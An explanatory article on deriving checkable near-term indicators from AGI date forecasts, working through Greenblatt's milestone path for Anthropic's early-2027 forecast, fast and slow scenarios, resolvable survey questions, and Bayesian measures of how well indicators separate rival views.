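# Deriving checkable near-term indicators from long-range AGI date forecasts

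## Why distant AGI dates are hard to check, and which views compete

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of skilled humans. Forecasters disagree about when it will arrive and what exactly would count, and they usually sum up their opinion in a single year, such as 2027 or 2050. Governments, companies and researchers have to make decisions well before most of those years, but they can work out what each forecast implies for the next two or three years and check that using indicators. An indicator is a measurable quantity or event that resolves within a few years and whose outcome is evidence about when AGI will arrive.

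### What a headline date contains

Forecasters spread the probability of AGI's arrival over many years. A headline date is one of those years together with its probability, as in "50% by 2047". The year is usually the median, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Sometimes it is the mode, the most likely year. The two differ because AGI might come soon but might also take many decades, and the long tail of late years makes the median later than the mode.

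In March 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI to become as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance of that happening by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Toby Ord, who discusses this forecast in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, remarks that most people hear a named year as the moment when they may start complaining that nothing has happened, yet Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 73% chance that AI would not reach this level by 2028.

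The year in a scenario can be mistaken for a median forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes superhuman AI arriving in 2027. Seven months after publication, the team added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Co-author Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had slipped to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely and changing it would have been annoying.

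### One name, several milestones

Forecasts also refer to different events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review for the RAND Corporation by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, lists eight definitions of AGI and related concepts, from doing "most economically valuable work" to changing the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Wording alone can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the "full automation of labor". Sarma and colleagues also separate three stages that forecasters tend to treat as one: a capability first exists somewhere, then people deploy it widely, then it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. So a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects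 no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

Two current sets of forecasts show the range of views. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the April and May answers of a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on short-range questions). The AI Futures Project forecasts a sequence of milestones and revises its forecasts every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives the April figures, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the November figures.

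| Milestone | What counts as reaching it | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | A leading AI company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Medians of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) and mid-2030 (Lifland) in April 2026: AI Futures Project |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human research team without AI | Likely in 2027: Lifland and colleagues |
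| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028: Lifland and colleagues |
| AGI, as the panel's question has it | A commercial system beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | Medians of 2050 (experts) and 2047 (superforecasters), if it comes before 2100: Forecasting Research Institute |

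The 2027 and 2050 dates in this table are not directly comparable, because they forecast different events under different conditions. A Superhuman AI Researcher need not be able to do a lawyer's job. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down; *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) states that they apply if progress is "as fast as is technically feasible". The panel's medians are conditional too. Panelists first gave the probability that most of them will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists (the median answer was 80%), and then gave the year assuming that this happens. For experts, multiplying that 80% by the 50% conditional chance of AGI by 2050 gives about a 40% chance by that year, so their unconditional 50% date lies between 2050 and 2065.

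A large disagreement remains after all these corrections. The closest match to the panel's AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which requires even greater skill. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, while the panel's experts gave their AGI roughly a 20% chance of arriving by 2039 (a 25% chance, times the 80%). The later group answered six months after the earlier one and had newer evidence, but only extraordinary news in that time could explain so large a gap.

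### How little waiting teaches

Suppose two forecasters at the start of 2027 agree on a definition. One says 50% by the end of 2047, the other 50% by the end of 2029. Suppose also, for simplicity, that each thinks the chance of AGI is the same every year until it arrives. If a forecaster's 50% date is N years away, the chance of AGI within the next n years is then

1 − 0.5^(n/N).

The forecaster with the later date has N = 21, which implies about a 3% chance of AGI each year. The one with the earlier date has N = 3, or about 21% each year. The first puts the probability of AGI by the end of 2028 (n = 2) at about 6%, and the second puts it at about 37%.

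The later forecaster gave a 94% chance that those two years would pass without AGI, and the earlier one gave 63%. If they do, the likelihood ratio (the probability of an outcome under one view divided by its probability under another) is 94 to 63, or about 1.5 to 1, in favour of the later forecast. Someone who began undecided between the two would then be at 60 to 40. Reaching odds of 4 to 1 would take seven years without AGI, and 10 to 1 would take nearly twelve, until about 2038. AGI arriving by the end of 2028 would be stronger evidence, about 6 to 1 in favour of the earlier forecaster, but it would come too late for anyone who had wanted to prepare.

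The constant chance is a simplification. Tom Davidson's fuller model of the same general kind uses the chance of AGI arriving in each period, given that it has not arrived so far; Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative Priors* reports its central estimate as 8% by 2036. Real forecasts also concentrate probability around favoured years, and a tightly concentrated forecast is easier to prove wrong. If a forecast gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, then 2027 passing without it would favour a later forecast by a factor of roughly 1.5 to 2.8 in a single year. So short, confident forecasts can be checked, but long ones barely can, and forecasters can move their dates in the meantime. Sarma and colleagues describe a pattern in a small set of old predictions, which placed AGI 15 to 25 years ahead no matter when they were made.

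### What "scaling works" can mean

Much of the dispute over AGI dates comes from disagreement about scaling, which means training the current kind of model with more data and more computing power (compute). The strong scaling hypothesis holds that scaling current methods will be enough to reach AGI. Branwen (2020), in *The scaling hypothesis*, argued early on that neural networks show new abilities as they are trained with more data and compute. Weaker hypotheses accept that scaling helps but hold that AGI also needs something else, or that something limits what the added capability achieves. For example, *Position* (2026), which looks to agentic systems rather than one ever-larger model, accepts that scaling is effective but argues that each further step brings a smaller gain.

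Philosophers have drawn the line in another place, and their version explains why the argument has been so hard to settle. For Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, the weak hypothesis is a statement about prediction error. A model's error on data it has not seen falls as a power law of the compute spent on training:

error = a × compute^k,

where a is a constant and k, in the early measurements across different tasks, lies between −0.07 and −0.35. With ten times the compute, error falls by about 15% at one end of that range and 55% at the other. This claim could fail, since the curve could flatten. But few people care about prediction error for its own sake. They care about the authors' strong hypothesis, that new cognitive abilities appear as error falls, and this one cannot fail as it stands, because its proponents do not say which abilities will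 appear or when.

The same complaint applies to a bare AGI date, and forecasters can address it the same way, by naming the abilities and deadlines in advance. The choice of measure then matters a good deal. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which GPT models' gains in arithmetic looked sudden when the researchers scored answers as right or wrong, but smooth when they gave credit for near misses.

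### Four views of what comes next

The self-acceleration view adds a feedback loop to the strong hypothesis. On this view, scaling current methods will soon automate AI research, which will then speed progress sharply and bring AGI within a few years. The AI Futures Project holds this view, and the forecast of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fits it. In early 2025 he expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030.

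On the steady-trend view, scaling will keep producing progress at roughly the measured rate, and progress will accelerate greatly only once AI research is almost fully automated. Greenblatt (2025) reasoned along these lines in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. Companies had by then trained several models much bigger than GPT-4, and Greenblatt found that progress had been somewhat faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps.

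Others expect scaling to improve AI at well-defined tasks but think AGI needs new ideas, for example for learning on the job. The programmer Andrej Karpathy said in October 2025 that AI agents would take another decade to work, and guests on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast were making similar arguments at the time. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, written when OpenAI's o3 model was new, says that AGI within three or four years would take at least one breakthrough a year as large as the arrival of reasoning models.

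The slow-diffusion view holds that whatever AI can do in the laboratory, its effects on the world will arrive over decades, as with earlier general technologies. Narayanan takes this position in *AI as Normal Technology*, a project with Sayash Kapoor. The usual precedent is electricity, where productivity gains across American manufacturing trailed adoption by two to four decades. Sarma and colleagues warn against relying too heavily on this precedent, since software spreads faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Because the slow-diffusion view concerns how AI capabilities reach the economy, it is compatible with any of the other three views, and a test of what models can do will not refute it.

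People move between these positions, sometimes quickly. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recounts how Karpathy, two months after his remark about a decade, tried newer coding agents and described a "magnitude-9 earthquake" in the profession. As far as Wiblin could tell, nobody had solved learning on the job in between; more scaling and more reinforcement learning had been enough. This is evidence against the claim that useful agents had to wait for a breakthrough, but much weaker evidence against the claim that AGI has to. Other forecasters changed their views too. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasts, whose dates moved earlier in 2023 and 2024 and mostly later in 2025. Everyone in it who revised their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

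Wiblin names four questions that still divide people who expect superintelligence around 2028 from those who think it is 15 or more years away. How broad must AI's skills be before it can improve itself without human help? Do current models lack some crucial ability, such as original insight, that current training can hardly provide? Does training on tasks with checkable answers, such as coding, also improve work whose quality no program can check? Would fully automated research run much faster, or would a lack of compute stall it? Only the second question is directly about whether scaling is enough. If a lack of compute would stall research, the self-acceleration view could be wrong even if AI took over every researcher's job.

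### From a date to something checkable

Karpathy reversed his view in response to near-term evidence, but nobody had written down beforehand what a good coding agent in December 2025 would show. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* takes a more careful approach, setting out the slowest and fastest scenarios its author finds credible, then looking for where they would differ within a year or two, such as whether people really hand long tasks to AI agents, or whether progress in mathematics and coding carries over to messier work. Sarma and colleagues suggest more specific markers. They say planners should revisit the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI completes multiweek software projects on its own, or if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research.

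Getting from a headline date to a usable set of such markers takes six steps:

1. State the forecast in full: the milestone, the year, the probability, and any condition such as "no deliberate slowdown".
2. Derive a path, meaning what should be true in one, two and three years if the forecast is right.
3. Select the points on the path where rival views expect different things. A result that all four views predict cannot choose between them, however impressive it is.
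4. Measure, under resolution criteria fixed in advance: a written rule that gives the source, the threshold, the deadline, and a fallback in case the source disappears.
5. Grade each prediction when its deadline comes, including the embarrassing ones.
6. Revise the headline date by as much as the results warrant, which will often be less than the news of the month suggests.

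## Turning a distant date into a dated path of milestones

Anthropic wrote in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. But Anthropic had named hardly any milestones along the way, apart from CEO Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon write nearly all code. Greenblatt tried to supply the missing milestones in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*. He thought the forecast very unlikely to come true and wanted to be able to check it before mid-2027.

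### Fixing what the forecast claims

Amodei had described powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It could use a computer as any remote worker does, work alone for days or weeks, and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Nobody can grade that as it stands, because people could argue indefinitely about whether a machine is smarter than a laureate. Greenblatt asked instead what work such an AI could take over, and inferred that it could do:

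- all or nearly all AI research and development, at least about as fast as human researchers would
- all or nearly all the remote work in scientific research at any one company or laboratory, in most relevant fields, once it has the necessary background
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to cover perhaps a quarter of that work in America at once.

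The list defines powerful AI by its capabilities, so powerful AI could exist even if regulation, caution or a shortage of chips kept most offices from changing.

Greenblatt read "early 2027" as the first four months of the year and, to be generous, put the test at the start of July. If AI obviously cannot do any of this work by then, the forecast has failed. Automation of AI research should be the easiest part to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. Judging science and office work could take longer, since an AI needs time to pick up the knowledge a job depends on, and a company might keep its strongest model to itself for a while.

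Anthropic never gave a probability, and its wording varied. It wrote "we expect" in its announcement, but its formal submission to the White House said only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Greenblatt settled on about 50%. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 50% will still miss half the time, so a miss in July 2027 would be weak evidence on its own. The 50% also covers earlier dates, and Greenblatt reckoned that it implied more than a 25% chance of powerful AI before October 2026. A path that ends in March 2027 is therefore near the middle of what such a forecaster should expect, and much slower than the fastest possibilities.

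### Working backward from the date

For the intermediate steps Greenblatt borrowed the scenario of Kokotajlo and colleagues, *AI 2027*, which already ran from stumbling agents in mid-2025 to superhuman AI. He guessed that Anthropic had something similar in mind, because powerful AI could hardly come so soon unless AI greatly sped up AI research. He then squeezed the scenario into the time available:

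1. Find the end point in the scenario. Powerful AI falls about halfway between two of its milestones, the Superhuman AI Researcher and the Superhuman Remote Worker, and the scenario gets there in September 2027.
2. Find the present in the scenario. Greenblatt judged that AI in October 2025 was about four months behind, which made it equivalent to the scenario's June 2025.
3. Count the months. The scenario takes 27 months from June 2025 to September 2027. Anthropic's date left 17, from October 2025 to March 2027.
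4. Divide. 17/27 is about 0.6, so everything has to happen in about 60% of the scenario's time.
5. Rescale the milestones. In the scenario a superhuman coder arrives six months before the end point. In the compressed version it arrives about three and a half months before, which Greenblatt placed in December 2026.
6. Fill in the gaps, with progress speeding up as AI does more of the work.

| Date | Speedup of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
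|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3x | Completes about half of the engineering tasks that take 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8x | Completes most day-long tasks; engineers write very little code by hand |
| June 2026 | Almost 3x | Completes most two-week tasks, and nearly all that take a day or two |
| September 2026 | 5x | Completes most tasks of many months; does a junior research engineer's job with a little management |
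| December 2026 | No figure | Does all or nearly all research engineering |
| February 2027 | No figure | Does all or nearly all AI research and development |
| March 2027 | No figure | Is powerful AI |

A task's length is the time needed by a competent engineer who has the right skills but does not know the particular task. A 5x speedup means AI is worth as much to the company as having all its research engineers work five times as fast at their whole job, meetings and design included. Output need not rise fivefold, because it also depends on things like computing power for experiments.

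Between March and June 2026, the typical task on this path grows from one working day to ten, which means doubling about every four weeks. According to Wiblin, task length had been doubling every four to seven months on the tests run by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Greenblatt expected growth much closer to that trend. He forecast a speedup of about 1.75x by the end of 2026, with AI typically finishing tasks of nearly a day, which is roughly the level the path reaches in March. He gave powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance.

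Defenders of the path can reply that AI will accelerate AI research long before it can do all the engineering. Greenblatt answered that even engineers working 10x faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since progress also depends on other things. Defenders can also argue that task length will grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling easier than the last. That is possible, but for the path to hold, almost the full effect would have to appear within the next two doublings.

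He had more sympathy for people who distrusted the trend lines altogether. In eighteen months, AI had gone from barely being able to do software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to automate it fully. Partly for this reason, he gave a 15% chance that AI would be speeding up engineers by more than 10x at the end of 2026. Even then, he thought powerful AI might come one to four years after fully automated engineering, because the last few skills could take longer to develop.

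The same arithmetic works for other dates. In autumn 2025 Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI announced an internal goal of automated AI research by March 2028. The path in the table reaches that point in February 2027, 16 months after its start, while OpenAI's date is 29 months after the start. Multiplying every interval by 29/16, or about 1.8, moves the 3x speedup to the end of 2026, the 5x speedup to about June 2027, and fully automated research engineering to about November 2027. Pachocki warned that the dates might be quite wrong, and Greenblatt could not tell to what extent they were a prediction rather than just an ambitious goal.

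### Deciding in advance what each result would mean

Greenblatt also wrote down how he would change his mind in each case, and how he thought Anthropic should.

| What 2026 brings | Greenblatt's own dates | Anthropic's dates |
|---|---|---|
| The path holds through June: about 3x, and tasks of several weeks | Much earlier: 20% on full automation of AI research before May 2027, with a median of mid-2029 | Somewhat more confidence in early 2027 |
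| Faster than he expected, slower than the path | Earlier | Later, depending on the details |
| What he expected: about 1.75x, and nearly day-long tasks by December | Slightly later, with less chance of full automation before 2029 | Much later, with an admission that the forecast was wrong |
| Slower than he expected: little or no speedup even by December | Later, with more chance that powerful AI is a long way off | Later still |

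If progress landed between the two forecasts, Greenblatt and Anthropic should have moved toward each other. The row for Greenblatt's own expectation shows his date moving later, although a forecaster who knows that the most likely news will push a date back should arguably push it back today. He explains that a good chance of a small move later was balanced by a small chance of a very large move earlier.

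By spring, the results were falling between the two forecasts. At the start of April, in Redwood Research's *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), he estimated that AI was speeding up engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic by 1.6x, up from 1.4x in January. He guessed that Anthropic's best internal model matched the company's engineers on tasks of about five hours. The path had 1.8x and day-long tasks in March, though this time he was comparing AI with engineers who already knew the code, a harder standard. Days later, Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and he raised his estimate for research engineering to about 1.75x, a figure he had not expected until December.

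Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) gives just under 30% for full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, up from about 15%. The forecaster moved in the direction he had said he would, starting in February. The biggest surprise was AI's performance on large software projects whose results a program can check easily. He had expected AI to manage projects of this kind about four times as long as the tasks it manages in METR's tests, but the factor seemed to be about 20. The path had placed such projects, for instance rewriting the Rust compiler from scratch, in October or November 2026. By March AI was completing many months' worth of comparable work, although the code was poor and engineers as a whole were not yet 1.8x faster. Because milestones can arrive out of order, each needs to be graded separately.

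In April, Greenblatt again committed in advance to how evidence would change his forecast. Anthropic had reported a staff survey in which the average productivity gain from Mythos was about 4x. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he doubted that the company was getting the equivalent of staff working four times as fast, but said that if it were, his median for the Automated Coder would move from four years away to about 1.3 years. He guessed that some people at Anthropic would push their own dates back if the true figure turned out much lower than they thought. A number that would change both sides' forecasts is worth considerable effort to measure.

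### Writing a fast and a slow scenario

Compression requires a forecast with a date and a detailed scenario. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, which Steve Newman wrote in January 2025, instead uses a pair of scenarios, one slow and one fast, and requires neither. Newman defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95% of economic activity, including jobs that do not exist yet. In his slow scenario, which leaves out wars and deliberate pauses, AI in 2035 is at least as embedded in daily life as the smartphone, but the world runs much as before. Even in his fast scenario, AGI would need several strokes of luck to arrive before the end of 2028.

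| Question | Slow scenario | Fast scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Do better reasoning models help outside mathematics and code? | Only on tidy tasks with right and wrong answers | Also on tasks with no clear answer |
| Do people use AI agents? | Results are mostly poor, and agents are still a promise after 2030 | Adoption is wide in 2026, on tasks of hours and then longer |
| How often do major breakthroughs come? | Every few years | At least once a year, probably including a way to learn continuously |
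| Who benefits? | People who find pieces of work they can package for an AI | Ordinary users too, because AI fits itself to a job as a new employee would |
| What happens to spending on data centres? | Growth slows, perhaps with a temporary pullback | It keeps growing geometrically |
| How much does AI speed up AI research? | About 2x for the people looking for breakthroughs | Gains feed on themselves |

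Newman thought the speedup of AI research mattered most, but he feared that nobody outside the AI companies would see it, so he limited his list to things the public could observe. He wrote that on a fast path, many of them should show major progress in 2025 and more or less all of them in 2026.

The 2x in the slow scenario comes from Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If AI makes a fraction f of someone's work s times faster and leaves the rest alone, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

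1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI makes half the work 10x faster, the overall gain is about 1.8x, and even at 1,000x faster it is just under 2x. So anyone watching for large speedups should pay most attention to the work AI does not help with. The 5x speedup in Greenblatt's path for September 2026 requires AI to help with more than 80% of a research engineer's work, which includes meetings.

A pair of scenarios avoids guessing what a particular forecaster believes, and it covers developments beyond a single company's engineering department. But Newman attached no probabilities, and some of his markers are vague, such as whether OpenAI's o3 would consistently "wow" people. His list also groups developments that can arrive without each other, as happened with useful coding agents and continual learning at the end of 2025.

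In the comments under Newman's essay, Greenblatt asked whether Newman would change his view of AGI by 2030 if AI made researchers at a leading company 10x as productive by January 2027, which Greenblatt then considered about 20% likely. He suspected not, because so much of Newman's list depended on breakthroughs. Another commenter doubted that anything short of AGI could more than double research productivity, arguing that good ideas and computing power for experiments are scarce. After a long exchange, the commenter and Greenblatt agreed that they differed on whether scaling would produce AI that handles most of an AI company's software engineering by itself, and on whether cheap and very fast engineering would then speed up research much. Software tasks of increasing length can test the first point, but testing the second requires measuring research itself.

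### Asking the same people about near and far

Forecasters can also do the derivation themselves. An organiser asks the same people for the probability of a near-term result, the probability of AGI by some later date, and what the later probability would become if the near-term result did or did not happen. The answers have to fit together:

P(far) = P(near) × P(far, if near happens) + P(no near) × P(far, if it does not).

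Greenblatt's published figures nearly fill in this equation. He gave powerful AI by early 2027 a 6% chance, rising to about 15% if the path held through June 2026. He did not say how likely he thought that was. If it was 15%, then

0.06 = 0.15 × 0.15 + 0.85 × P(far, if it does not),

and the missing number is about 4%. The June milestones could more than double his probability of powerful AI by early 2027, but missing them would hardly lower it. The figures also imply that only about three-eighths of that 6% ran through the June milestones. The rest had to come by some other route, which fits his remark that powerful AI so soon would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough.

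A panel allows a further check of whether the forecasters who expect the near-term result also expect AGI earlier. If they do not, either the result has little to do with AGI or the panel has not thought about the connection. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) was a pilot study of this kind, in which forecasters considered both faster AI research and its consequences. People who give both answers in one sitting may adjust one to look consistent. Asking for the near-term forecast first, and not letting anyone revise it, reduces this risk.

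The AI Futures Project makes the connection explicit with a simple model that calculates a date for the Automated Coder from three inputs. One input is present coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, and anyone with a better measurement can enter it and see how far the date moves. The group reported that in the first quarter of 2026 its reading of new evidence moved Kokotajlo's median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028.

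Near-term forecasts should be given as ranges. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, from early 2026, describes a forecast that by the end of the year the best AI would complete 24-hour software tasks about half the time, with a 20th percentile of around 15 hours. Within about a month, the forecaster said this was too low. Because the forecast included percentiles, readers could see how big the surprise was.

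### Writing a question that can resolve

The path's milestone for June 2026 was "Engineers are accelerated almost 3x", but nobody could have determined whether it had been met. That spring, Kokotajlo was weighing estimates of coding uplift that ranged from 1.04x, which he took as roughly a lower bound, to the 4x reported in a survey of Anthropic's staff. He settled on 2x. The milestone was still far off if the lowest estimate was right, and already passed if the highest was.

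Part of the trouble is that people use one phrase for several quantities. Greenblatt distinguishes these:

- How much faster would everyone have to work, without AI, for the company to be as productive as it is now?
- How many times more staff of the same quality would it need, without AI, to be as productive?
- How much longer would last week's work have taken without AI?
- What share of the work does AI do?

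Greenblatt's path uses the question about working faster. Tripling the staff is worth much less than tripling everyone's speed, because people have to coordinate and some steps can't be done in parallel. Asking about last week's work gives inflated answers, because people with AI tools take on jobs that suit the tools. In April 2026, Greenblatt thought that asking about last week's work might yield anything from 3x to 20x at companies where the true speedup was 1.6x.

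The source of an indicator needs as much care as the quantity it measures. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey showed very little about the level of risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and METR's earlier research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Greenblatt would ideally have an outside organisation run the survey. He also cares more about reaching employees who understand the definition and take an interest in AI forecasting than about a representative sample. That could bias the results, because staff who follow forecasting may be the ones who expect the most from AI. Testing whether all respondents understand the definition seems a better filter than selecting for interest.

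Sources can also give out. By July 2026 the best models had reached the top of METR's test suite, and Wiblin could say only that they often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. A question that needed a reading of 40 hours would have had nothing to resolve it. With these problems in mind, the milestone might become:

> Will AI make Anthropic's research engineers at least 3x faster in June 2027? "3x faster" means that the company would be equally productive if its research engineers had no AI newer than 2020 but did their whole job, including meetings, three times as fast. An outside organisation surveys at least 50 research engineers and their managers between 1 June and 31 July 2027. Each respondent explains the definition correctly before writing in a number. The question resolves Yes if the median is at least 3.0 and No if it is lower. If nobody publishes such a survey by 31 October 2027,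 three judges, named when the question opens, each estimate the number from public evidence, and the median of their estimates is used instead. If fewer than two judges will give an estimate, the question is void.

The question is void if data are missing, because a company's failure to report is not evidence that its engineers are slow. Respondents write in a number so that nobody has to choose between "2x" and "5x". Asking the same question with thresholds of 2x and 5x would also be sensible, since with only one threshold, medians of 1.2 and 2.9 both count as No.

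### Where a derived path can mislead

Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic expected fairly smooth progress. Someone who expects a sudden breakthrough has no reason to predict 1.8x in one quarter and 3x in the next, so missing those milestones wouldn't count against their forecast. Greenblatt estimated that breakthroughs big enough to break the trend in automated software engineering happen about once a decade, which gives roughly a one in eight chance of one in the 16 months before March 2027. Anyone who relies on a breakthrough should explain why the odds are better than that. He also expected large breakthroughs to take a while to have their full effect, because researchers must work out how to use them, so even a jump should produce some months of visible acceleration.

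Anthropic could also disown the path because a critic wrote it. Greenblatt says he was trying to construct the best version of somebody else's view, and he asked for corrections. He allowed that Anthropic might expect AI to speed up research less than his path assumes but also expect less work to remain once engineering is automated, which would mean lower speedups in 2026 and the same final date. The remedy is for forecasters to write their own milestones, or at least to accept or amend a critic's version before the results are in. Greenblatt said he would keep more trust in people who had made such predictions and admitted it when they failed.

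A missed milestone lowers the probability of an early date by an amount that depends on how strongly the forecast implied the milestone. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, and that the June milestones would appear in 80% of the cases where it arrives by then and in 5% of the cases where it does not. If June passes without them, that person's probability should fall from 50% to about 17%. If the person instead expects a late jump, so that the milestones would appear in only 40% of the cases where powerful AI arrives by then, the probability should fall only to about 39%.

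The path's milestone for December 2026 was AI that does nearly all research engineering, and AI has probably not reached it. Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), and a projection quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts near-full automation plausibly at the end of 2027. On speed, however, Greenblatt's forecast looks worse than the path he doubted. The path had AI making engineers 5x faster in September, while Greenblatt forecast 1.75x for the end of the year. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and infers, very uncertainly, that AI makes the company's researchers about 10x faster.

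## Measuring how well an indicator separates rival views

An AGI forecast can yield dozens of dated milestones, but most don't help check it because rival views predict them too. Choosing a good indicator requires estimating how probable a result is if one view is correct and how probable it is if the rival view is correct.

### From two probabilities to a change of mind

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

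odds after the result = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Someone who gives one view 30% and its rival 70% has odds of 3 to 7. If both views gave the result the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change.

In this hypothetical example with invented numbers, a reader assigns a 30% probability to a fast view, in which AI soon speeds up AI research and AGI follows within a few years, and 70% to a slow view. Two indicators will resolve within a year. Indicator A succeeds if an AI company's revenue passes a certain threshold, and indicator B succeeds if the pace of AI research doubles.

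| | A: revenue passes a mark | B: research pace doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the fast view | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability under the slow view | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Reader's overall chance of success | 83% | 25% |
| Likelihood ratio of a success | 1.125 | 6 |
| Belief in the fast view after a success | 33% | 72% |
| Belief in the fast view after a failure | 18% | 16% |
| Expected information gain | 0.012 bits | 0.19 bits |

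If B succeeds, the odds rise from 3:7 (30%) to 18:7 (72%). If A succeeds, they rise only to 3.375:7 (about 33%), so the reader has almost no reason to change their estimate, even though the fast view predicted revenue better.

A failure of A would be much more informative. It is twice as likely under the slow view, so it would take the reader down to 18%, nearly as far as a failure of B would. But the reader gives it only a 17% chance. A fair comparison of the two indicators has to weight both outcomes by their probability.

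### Expected information gain

The usual way to do this starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For someone who gives one of two views probability p, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 bit at 50% and zero when the person is certain. At 30% it is 0.88 bits. The expected information gain is the present entropy minus the average entropy after the result:

gain = H(before) − [P(success) × H(after success) + P(failure) × H(after failure)].

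For B, that is 0.88 − (0.25 × 0.86 + 0.75 × 0.63), or about 0.19 bits. The same calculation for A gives about 0.012 bits, so B is expected to provide about 16 times as much information. Learning outright which view is correct would provide the full 0.88 bits, of which B is expected to provide 22% and A about 1.3%. These percentages are useful for comparing people who start with very different beliefs, since someone who is already nearly certain has few bits left to gain.

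*The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world* includes a short program for the calculation. The program labels its output as bits but uses base-10 logarithms, so it would give 0.058 for B. The choice of base doesn't affect the rankings.

Revenue can still be a useful subject for an indicator if the threshold is higher than A's. Raising it until the probability of meeting it is 0.5 under the fast view and 0.1 under the slow view increases the expected gain to 0.13 bits, 11 times what it was. Forecasters often choose round numbers or the next obvious milestone, but they would learn more from a threshold that they would expect to be met under one view and not the other.

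B's score depends heavily on the slow view's probability of 0.1. If that should have been 0.3, a success would take the reader only to 46%, and the expected gain would fall to 0.06 bits. People are bad at telling small probabilities apart, and a small error in one can change a likelihood ratio a lot.

Research pace is also hard to measure. Suppose the available survey reports a doubling 90% of the time when one has happened, and 20% of the time when none has. The probability of a reported doubling is then 0.62 under the fast view and 0.27 under the slow one. The ratio drops from 6 to 2.3, and a reported doubling raises the reader's probability for the fast view to about 50%, instead of 72%. Even so, the noisy version of B provides about 0.08 bits of information, nearly seven times as much as a perfectly audited revenue figure at the original mark, although the revenue figure is easier to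 grade.

A reader's possible future beliefs, weighted by how likely the reader thinks each one is, average out to the reader's present belief. For B, 0.25 × 72% + 0.75 × 16% = 30%. So nobody can coherently expect a coming result to shift their own belief on average, though they can expect it to shift the other side's.

### When several indicators count as one

If the reader adds indicator C, a second measure of research pace with the same probabilities as B, and both succeed, multiplying the two ratios gives 36, which would raise the fast view from 30% to 94%. Multiplying is correct only if, within each view, B's success doesn't change the probability of C's. If B and C come from two surveys of the same engineers, C will nearly always succeed when B does. If C always matched B, it would add no information, and the probability of the fast view would stay at 72%.

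The right ratio for C is its probability given the fast view and B's success, divided by its probability given the slow view and B's success. If those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the ratio is about 1.3, and the reader ends at 77%.

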